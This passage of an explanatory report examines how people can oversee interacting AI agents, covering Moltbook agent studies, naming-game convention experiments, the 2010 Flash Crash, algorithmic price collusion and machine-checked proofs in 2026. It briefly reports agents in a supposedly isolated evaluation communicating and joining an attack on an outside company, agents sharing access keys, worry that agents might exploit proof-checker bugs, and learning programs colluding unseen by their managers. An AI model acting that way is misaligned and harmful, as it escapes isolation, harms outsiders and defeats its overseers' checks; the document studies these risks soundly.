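A few scripts distort these averages. In Li's smaller sample, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. But the pattern continued after that burst of comments. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook's first six months with Reddit in the first half of 2008, when Reddit had just begun letting users create communities. They sorted every connected group of three members by who had commented on whom. Moltbook had far more groups in which one member commented on two others and neither responded, while Reddit had more chains of comments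 and more mutual exchange.

### Norms and lasting groups

A norm requires members to adjust to one another. Li, Li and Zhou looked for such adjustment in Moltbook's first weeks and found what they call "interaction without influence". They split each agent's posts into successive batches of, for example, ten, and tested whether each new batch moved towards the best-rated posts of the previous batch and away from the worst-rated. The batches moved this way no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it. The most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the site who the important members were, the answers did not converge and often named members or posts that did not exist.

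Votes help to enforce norms on human forums, but agents on Moltbook rarely used them to punish. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The agents' actions did not get harmful material removed, and the researchers found passwords, access keys and instructions for break-ins left in public view.

Lasting groups were also weak on Moltbook. On Reddit, communities that shared many members also covered similar subjects. Di Ciocco and colleagues scored this similarity at 0.61, compared with 0.34 for random groupings. On Moltbook the score was 0.43, compared with 0.35 for random groupings, and the communities' content drifted further from their names over time. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* does report distinct writing styles in different communities, but attributes them to the agents each community attracts rather than to members adopting the local style.

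*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It found that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human forums, for example in how activity is distributed and how discussions branch. Both findings can be true, because a few very busy members and many quiet ones can produce a distribution of activity like that of a human forum even if none of them ever learns from another.

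Lai and colleagues did find that individual agents' contributions became less varied over time, though this wasn't a norm. They measured how much an agent's contributions within a week differed in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents scored 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, and agents also became slightly more like one another. Li, Li and Zhou had found hardly any drift in individual agents, but they measured the centre of an agent's output, which can stay where it is while the range around it shrinks.

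### The naming game

Agents can form conventions under other conditions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli adapted a game from an earlier experiment with people. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

1. A program picks two agents at random from a group of 24, all running on the same language model.
2. Each agent sees a list of ten letters in random order and chooses one without knowing the other's choice. The instructions don't mention that a group exists.
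3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and the points, and sees it before its next turn. The program then picks another pair.

The game gives agents no reason to consider what the whole group does. Yet with each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter, and with three of them it did so by round 15. Groups of 200 did too. The game provided two things Moltbook largely lacked, a reward for agreeing and a record of past encounters that the agent had to consult. It was also far simpler, with identical agents making one small choice. It therefore shows that populations of language models can form conventions, but not that they will do so in real-world settings.

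Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a settled convention. They let a group agree on one of two letters, then added agents that always gave the other. In similar experiments with people, the minority needed to change the convention was about 25 per cent. Among language models it ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure came from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough. Groups running on another model, Llama 3.1, abandoned the weaker letter even without added agents. Anyone hoping to protect a population of agents from manipulation would have to test that population, since results from people or other models may not apply to it.

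Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have reproduced a known result from descriptions of the naming game in their training text. The experimenters answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that both the favoured letter and the strength of the preference varied from model to model. Memory of the published game could explain why a group agrees, but it's much harder to see how it could explain why one model's groups favour a particular letter.

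### What tests of a single agent miss

That preference is the most important result for anyone who tests AI systems one at a time. Ashery and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 agent with no history to choose between Q and M 10,000 times. It chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from a fair coin. The choices were still balanced after one game, but by the third game, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

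The bias lay in how the model reacted to certain histories. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, returns to M 85 per cent of the time. When the letters are swapped, it returns to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Play within the group enlarges the difference. If 56.3 per cent of choices are M and partners choose independently, about 62 per cent of successful matches will be on M, because 0.563² is greater than 0.437². Success makes an agent stick to its letter, so M's lead grows until everyone uses it.

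A tester could in principle find this by feeding one agent invented histories, but there are too many to try. With two letters, each game has four possible outcomes, so five games make 1,024 histories. With ten letters, each game has 100 outcomes, so five games make ten billion. Only the group determines which of these histories occur. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that simple machines can produce unintended results once they are numerous and depend on one another, with trading programs among its examples.

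Agents can do more together than hold the empty conversations seen on Moltbook. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an evaluation and about 700 had joined an attack on an outside company.

### Owners, instigators and spectators

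At Moltbook's peak, agents left 2.2 million comments in a day, about 25 a second. Nobody could read them as they came in, but the posts were in plain language and researchers could copy and analyse them later. Spectators could not understand the site because they could not tell who was behind a post, rather than because of the volume, and even the researchers have only partly worked out who was.

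Many owners tried to shape what their agents wrote. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. One owner fed his agent books and long conversations, which he described as giving it "a library card". Another advised, "Feed it something that is not about AI." Among owners whose agents wrote more varied posts, 69 per cent judged them by originality, against 39 per cent of the other owners. The study can't establish that the owners' efforts produced the variety, partly because some may have written posts themselves. But it suggests that people remained a source of new material in a network where posts otherwise tended to be repetitive. Other owners cared less about content, including one who "didn't really care too much about what it was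 saying" as long as his agent collected votes.

An agent that posted about "my human" did not necessarily act in that person's interest. Wiz found private messages in which agents had shared access keys for paid AI services, and anyone could read those messages because the database was exposed.

People also kept the power to shut Moltbook down, since the agents ran on their owners' computers and the site ran on its operators' servers. During the 44-hour shutdown no agent could post, and none could return until its owner had logged it in again. Butler's test was whether people could still give up their machines. Owners on Moltbook could easily switch their agents off, because almost nobody depended on what the agents did there.

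## The Flash Crash of 2010: a market too fast for people

Hardly anyone depended on Moltbook, but people's savings and pensions depend on the stock market. Programs did much of the trading there well before Saffo wrote. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged for no obvious reason and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Investigators could later examine records of every trade, so the crash is a good test of Saffo's premise that some systems are already beyond human comprehension.

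### How an electronic market works

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, which lists the prices at which people and programs are willing to buy and sell. Suppose a share has been trading at about $40 and the book holds these offers to buy:

| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $39.90 | 100 |
| $38.50 | 100 |
| $0.01 | 300 |

Someone who sells 100 shares immediately gets $39.90 each. Someone who tells the exchange to sell 500 at any price gets $39.90 each for the first 100, $38.50 each for the next 100, and one cent each for the last 300. The latest price is then one cent, although nothing has happened to the company. A market is *liquid* when it has enough orders near the current price to absorb a large sale without the price falling like this.

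Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell throughout the day. They earn the small difference between their buying and selling prices and try not to hold much stock. High-frequency traders are firms that also buy and sell all day, using programs that react in thousandths of a second. People write the programs and set their limits but do not review each trade, so the programs are agents in the sense defined earlier.

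### Thirty-six minutes

The main account of the crash is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The CFTC, which regulates futures, produced it with the SEC, which regulates shares. A future is a contract whose value depends on a later price. The crash began in the E-mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One E-mini contract was worth about $50,000.

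Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. At 2:32 pm New York time, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Earlier that year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to make a sale of that size, with people entering some of the orders by hand.

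High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, then began trading contracts with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

The selling program counted these trades as volume. If 1,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target would be to sell 90 in the next. If fast traders passed the same contracts around until the count reached 10,000, its target would be 900, although no new buyers had arrived.

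By 2:45:28 the book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard in the computers of CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini, stopped trading for five seconds. CME had set it to act when a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

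The share market had no such pause, and many individual shares kept falling. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could assess the situation. When these systems stopped, the firms' offers to buy disappeared, but the market stayed open to sellers. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at *stub quotes*, absurd prices that market makers had posted because they were required to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40, sold for one cent. Some orders to buy were also filled at stub quotes, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for $99,999.99.

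Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16, so a sale at $15 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood, and the seller lost more than half the share's value. The crash lasted 36 minutes, and the regulators published their full findings nearly five months later, on 30 September.

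### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, obtained records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, showing the buying and selling accounts. More than 15,000 accounts had traded. They picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They classified the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, about 190 of which were active on a typical day. The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of all trading in the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

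These 16 accounts were far too small to absorb the big sale. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the fund manager wanted to sell 75,000. They also traded much as they had before. Kirilenko and colleagues modelled how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and found that during the fall this pattern changed significantly for the market makers but almost not at all for the high-frequency traders.

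But the usual pattern could do harm. In the three days before the crash, the 16 accounts made about 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted a buyer's standing offer. Their share rose to 55 per cent for the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop. They quickly took the last of the good offers, which left slower traders with worse ones. On a calm day this only brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that in a falling market it speeds up the fall, and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

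That conclusion seems right, and it means an agent is even harder to tell from an ally. These programs behaved much as usual but did more harm because the market around them had changed. Watching them on ordinary days would have shown how they behaved, but not how much damage that behavior could do.

### Rival explanations and a prosecution

The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which denied that its sale had caused the fall. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that about 250 firms traded E-minis that hour. The data company Nanex argued that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found that about half its orders had demanded an immediate sale. They suspected that the trading which normally keeps the E-mini in line with a fund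 tracking the same index had broken down. Other researchers found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

Most of these explanations are compatible, since a large sale does more damage in a market already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010).

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao on American charges. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, and had used a customised program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called *spoofing*, makes it look as if many people want to sell, which tends to push the price down. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

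The plea does not settle how much Sarao contributed to the crash. According to the prosecutors, his program had run for more than two hours that day, but he switched it off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The regulators had studied the afternoon for months and did not mention him in their 2010 findings, which suggests that time alone doesn't guarantee that people will understand what happened.

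### Price jumps too quick to see

People could watch the Flash Crash as it happened. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for price jumps too short for people to watch. They counted a fall if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8 per cent (32 cents on a $40 share), all within 1.5 seconds. Rises had to meet the same criteria in the opposite direction. They found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, a dozen or more per trading day.

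*To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) gives an example of extreme trading within half a second, in shares of the oil company Suncor on an otherwise typical day. Trades from different exchanges reached the shared price feed after varying delays, and several successive trades often appeared at once, so anyone watching the feed saw events that had already finished.

Johnson and colleagues argued that the market enters an "all-machine phase" at these speeds, with frequent crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in check. Their count of these jumps is better supported than their theory, because very short jumps don't require a crowd of competing programs. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such jumps across several years and found that liquidity played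 the dominant role. A single large order can use up the orders in a thin order book in milliseconds, as in the $40 example. Under either explanation, the jumps were too fast for a person to intervene.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

The first response to the crash was a *circuit breaker* for individual shares, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. Gordon (2010), in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*, describes the trial version, which halted trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. About 30 of the 500 had fallen that far on 6 May. A fall in a $40 share would trigger the rule only after a trade at $36 or lower, so the person selling 500 shares in the earlier example would still have received one cent for each of the last 300 before trading stopped.

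*Price bands*, which US exchanges began introducing in 2013, prevent the bad trade itself. For most large companies they work as follows.

1. A computer averages the share's price over the past five minutes. Suppose the average is $40.
2. It sets limits 5 per cent either side, at $38 and $42, and the exchanges refuse any trade outside them.
3. The seller's first 200 shares go at $39.90 and $38.50 as before. The other 300 stay unsold at $38, because the next offer, at one cent, is below the limit.
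4. If those shares have found no buyer after 15 seconds, the exchange where the company is listed halts trading for at least five minutes, collects new orders and restarts with an auction.

The bands move with the average. If the price drifts down until the average is $38.50, the lower limit becomes about $36.58. A steady decline can therefore continue all day, as it should if the company is in trouble, and the rule does not need to identify the right price.

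A separate rule halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. In May 2010 the equivalent rule required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which the crash didn't reach. The 7 per cent limit halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

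These rules can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the price bands set off nearly 1,300 halts in 471 US shares and funds. A fund that holds shares in 100 companies is hard to value when several of those shares have stopped trading, so halts in some securities made others harder to trade. The exchanges later revised their procedures for reopening trading after a halt.

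### A rule instead of an ally

The Flash Crash supports part of Saffo's premise. For several minutes events moved too fast for anyone to judge whether a particular trade made sense, and better screens would not have helped much. But investigators did later work out most of what had happened, so the problem was mainly that people understood too late, as Wiener had feared.

The remedy fits neither of his alternatives, clever tools or allies. CME's safeguard compared a price movement with a threshold that people had chosen beforehand, without modeling the crash or estimating what the E-mini was worth. It gave traders five seconds to send new orders. That was little time for them to think, but it was long enough for their programs to stop competing to sell first.

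It is less certain how much of the recovery came from the pause, because this was a single case and buyers might have returned anyway. CME Group noted that the futures stopped falling when the pause began, while share prices, which had moved almost in step with them until then, kept falling. The exchange had an interest in promoting its own product, but the regulators' account gives the same timing. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require price limits and brief pauses in every market. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommended short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. Coordination matters because firms in the share market had paused one by one, leaving the remaining sellers with nobody to trade with.

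People therefore kept a role in the market, but instead of judging trades, they now decided how far a price could move before trading stopped, how the market would reopen and which trades to cancel. They could do this because every trade passes through an exchange's computers, and the law gives regulators authority over the exchanges. Butler's test gives a mixed result, because people could give up the machines for five seconds or fifteen minutes with little harm, but doing without them altogether would mean rebuilding the market.

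The method also depends on features that many systems lack. A price is one number that a simple program can monitor, and a market, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop safely for a short time.

### Programs that learn not to compete

A speed limit does not prevent harm that develops slowly. Economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Many of their experiments use *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and then adjusts its estimate for the action it took based on the result.

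Suppose two such programs both charge $10 for the same product. Either can win the other's customers by charging $9, but if the rival then cuts its own price, one round of higher profit is followed by many rounds of lower profit. After enough rounds, each program's estimate of the profit from undercutting falls, and both keep charging $10 without communicating. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that these programs often collude more than people do in experiments with small markets, and that studies of petrol stations and online shops support these results.

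Similar behaviour appears in simulated financial markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2022) let Q-learning programs act as market makers. The programs charged more than the competitive price, although the excess shrank as the number of programs grew.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied programs that traded on private information about an asset's value. Competition should make such traders act aggressively, which reveals the information through the price and reduces their profits. The programs learned to hold back instead. In some conditions, each treated a sudden price move as a sign that another had stopped holding back, and responded by trading aggressively for a while. In other conditions, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive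 trade lost money by chance, the program gave that strategy a low rating and rarely tried it again, so the rating was seldom corrected. Because the programs shared this flaw, they all traded cautiously and profited.

These are simulations, in which the programs can practise against the same rivals for far longer than a real market stays the same. Nobody has shown that learning programs collude in this way on a real stock exchange. If they did, price bands would not catch them, because prices need not move suddenly. Competition law would also be hard to apply, because it generally requires an agreement and the programs never make one.

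The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this possibility in a 2025 report on AI in the financial system, warning that trading programs might collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it or knowing about it. It also worried that programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, and that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once. Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend that regulators protect the diversity of the programs in a market, because programs that share the same information, speed and goals can fail together.

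Saffo's demand for machines that are on people's side is stronger here than in the Flash Crash, because the fault lies in what the programs have learned to do. But regulators don't need such machines to look for that fault. They could require a firm to hand over its program, then run it against copies of itself, as the economists did, and take as long as they needed to study the result.

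## Mathematics in 2026: machine proofs and human understanding

During the Flash Crash, people fell behind because events moved too fast. Mathematicians face no such deadline, so if they can't follow a machine's argument, the cause is its length or difficulty. Mathematics therefore tests a part of Saffo's premise that the stock market could not. Machines now produce some of the leading results in the field. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and released a proof far too long for anyone to read.

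### Checking and understanding

A proof derives a statement from agreed starting points by logical steps, which establishes it for every case at once. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Even a million examples like 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 would not prove this claim, but the following argument does. The claim is true for *n* = 1. If it is true for some *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it is also true for *n* + 1. It is therefore true for 2, then for 3, and so on.

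A reader can check each of those steps and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A square of dots with *n* on each side shows the connection. Enlarging it by one in each direction takes *n* dots along the top, *n* down one side and one in the corner, or 2*n* + 1 in total. Each odd number is therefore the number of dots that turns one square into the next. Someone who sees this can ask how many dots turn one cube into the next, and will soon have a similar theorem about cubes.

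Checking a result establishes that it is correct, while understanding it means grasping why. For most of history, mathematicians could hardly establish a result without understanding much of why it was true, because nobody could write a long correct proof without some idea of why it worked.

### How a computer checks a proof

Published proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and errors can go unnoticed in those gaps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking, because there are too many steps for people. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

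1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a library. The main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean compiles the proof, which means translating it into elementary logical steps.
4. A small program called the *kernel* tests every step against the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if a single one fails.

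A sound kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. If an AI system submitted a thousand wrong proofs and one right one, the kernel would accept only the right one.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales and a large team spent more than a decade formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. AI has sped up the work so much that *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can formalise their own papers.

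### Two old theorems and two new ones

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal version of the proof. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The formal version has 13 million lines of code, compared with 129 pages for the original (Udinmwen, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026), but the agents also had to formalise thousands of pages of earlier work that the original relies on.

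Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had £1 million in funding over five years for a less complete formalisation of a more modern proof. He compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed the result on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He added that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because it follows the early literature and number theorists already believed the theorem, but he was excited by what it implied for less certain work. Some papers assume results that are supposedly "known to the experts", and a machine that formalises those papers will expose every such assumption.

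The next large project did find a gap. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups, much as primes make up whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians proved over several decades that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few known families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, puts the proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom staff directed dozens of agents, which took 24 days to formalise it in 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a flaw in a published argument for one of the theorems the proof needs, and the formal proof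 uses a different argument.

Matrices are square tables of numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the school method for multiplying them takes about *n*³ multiplications for tables with *n* rows, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, and in November it released a second proof that no lower exponent is possible. With the best method, doubling *n* means about 4.8 times the work. The result won't speed up real computers, because it describes how the work grows for enormous tables.

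The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow. A formula predicts how many primes are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) reports that Alpöge published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day,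 reading one would take nearly 14 years. Alpöge had guided Claude for months and proposed the line of attack, but Claude worked out much of the argument in areas he had not mastered.

### What a person still has to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but only a person can say whether the statement is the one people meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*". The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as meaningful, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

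Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it as the statement that for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, *if* both are prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*. Choosing 4 for both *p* and *q* always satisfies this, because 4 isn't prime and so the sum doesn't matter. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and a careless reader might announce that Goldbach's conjecture had been proved. The correct version requires that *p* and *q* are prime *and* add up to *n*.

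The Riemann proof was well protected against such mistakes. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis written for Mathlib before anyone had a proof, so the statement could not have been written to suit one. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent programs had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

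So many checkers were needed because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an agent might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He had nevertheless built a checker that was formally proven never to accept a false proof, and volunteers ran it on the Riemann proof.

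For the classification of finite simple groups, checking the statement is much more work. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, most of them in a library written by AI, and had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the list would then lack a group that belongs on it and the proof should fail. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, since a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

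In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. The matrix result has a smaller mismatch between the formal version and the written theorem. According to Maier, the formal version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division. An older theorem shows that division makes no difference to the exponent in most settings, but a reader has to know that theorem to see that the gap is harmless.

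Saffo thought that people who can't check what machines do need machines that are on their side. Proof checking removes that need. Although nobody can follow 17 million lines, mathematicians don't have to trust Claude's intentions, because the same test would apply to a proof written by a hostile machine. The method works because mathematicians can say exactly what they want in a few lines and then test whether they have it. People who review machine-written code, or who ask an agent to look after their interests, can seldom do that.

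### Four colours

Mathematicians first faced this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer then showed that a map needing five colours and containing that arrangement could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needed five, so there could be no smallest one. Many mathematicians were unhappy because nobody could do all these checks by hand.

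William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, discussed the episode in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the answer, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He proposed that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing it.

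Thurston had learned this from an experience that now looks like a smaller version of the situation in 2026. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and proved one major theorem after another. Within a few years most other people had left the area, and colleagues were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". His proofs were correct, but they relied on ideas he had not taught anyone else, and he concluded that he had been giving people answers when they wanted ways of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods so that others could join in.

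### Understanding as the purpose

Several people made Thurston's case again in 2026. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and use. They were responding to OpenAI's announcement in September that smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down in finite time. In their view, OpenAI had supplied an answer, but a solution requires a proof that is both logical and intelligible. They also acknowledge that when Thurston gave mathematicians a grand idea with incomplete proofs, two critics complained that it had become a roadblock because nobody could safely build on it.

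The mathematician Terence Tao had given a more practical reason a few days earlier. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the Navier–Stokes problem mattered to him mainly for the new methods that people would invent while trying to solve it. In a post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) warned that an answer produced mostly by AI could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances", because people would lose their reason to look for those methods without having found them.

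Whether that happens depends on what people do next. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them. The paper for the first, on a simpler set of fluid equations, was readable. The paper for the second, a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, had a clear strategy but needed rewriting. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected that people would need some time to digest it, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take years, according to Torres's summary of his reaction.

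People can also come to understand a machine's proof quickly. OpenAI released its faster method for multiplying matrices on 2 October. Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), published on 27 October, explained the method and gave an explicit algorithm. By the end of November, Maier could list one independent human proof and two extensions to other number systems, and one team had shown that this style of argument could never bring the exponent below 9/4. In this case a machine's answer gave people more to think about, as Thurston's later work did.

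### Understanding as a habit

The opposing view is that understanding was only a means of getting correct results, and that mathematicians can drop it now that they have another. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has argued along these lines for decades and lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad.

The case for accepting proofs that nobody understands is stronger than most mathematicians like to admit. They relied on the classification of finite simple groups long before 2026, although hardly anyone had read all 15,000 pages of the proof. People outside mathematics care even less about why a theorem is true. Hales says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization", and a bridge designer gets that reliability from a correct theorem whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. Someone who values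 reliability above all can still want understanding, but needs a further reason for wanting it.

The usual defence of human understanding is that it leads to the next theorem. That was still true of the Riemann hypothesis, where Claude built on a strategy that came from years of human study. It is less true of OpenAI's October release, in which most of the results each came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. The defence will fail if machines start finding new theorems without human ideas.

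Two other defences of human understanding would survive. First, people can want to understand the primes for the same reason they want to understand the stars, and no machine can do that for them. Chess players kept playing after computers could beat them. Second, mathematicians could do without understanding many proofs, but someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what people meant, which requires understanding the definitions. A profession that gave up understanding altogether could not tell Goldbach's conjecture from the worthless version with *if* in it.

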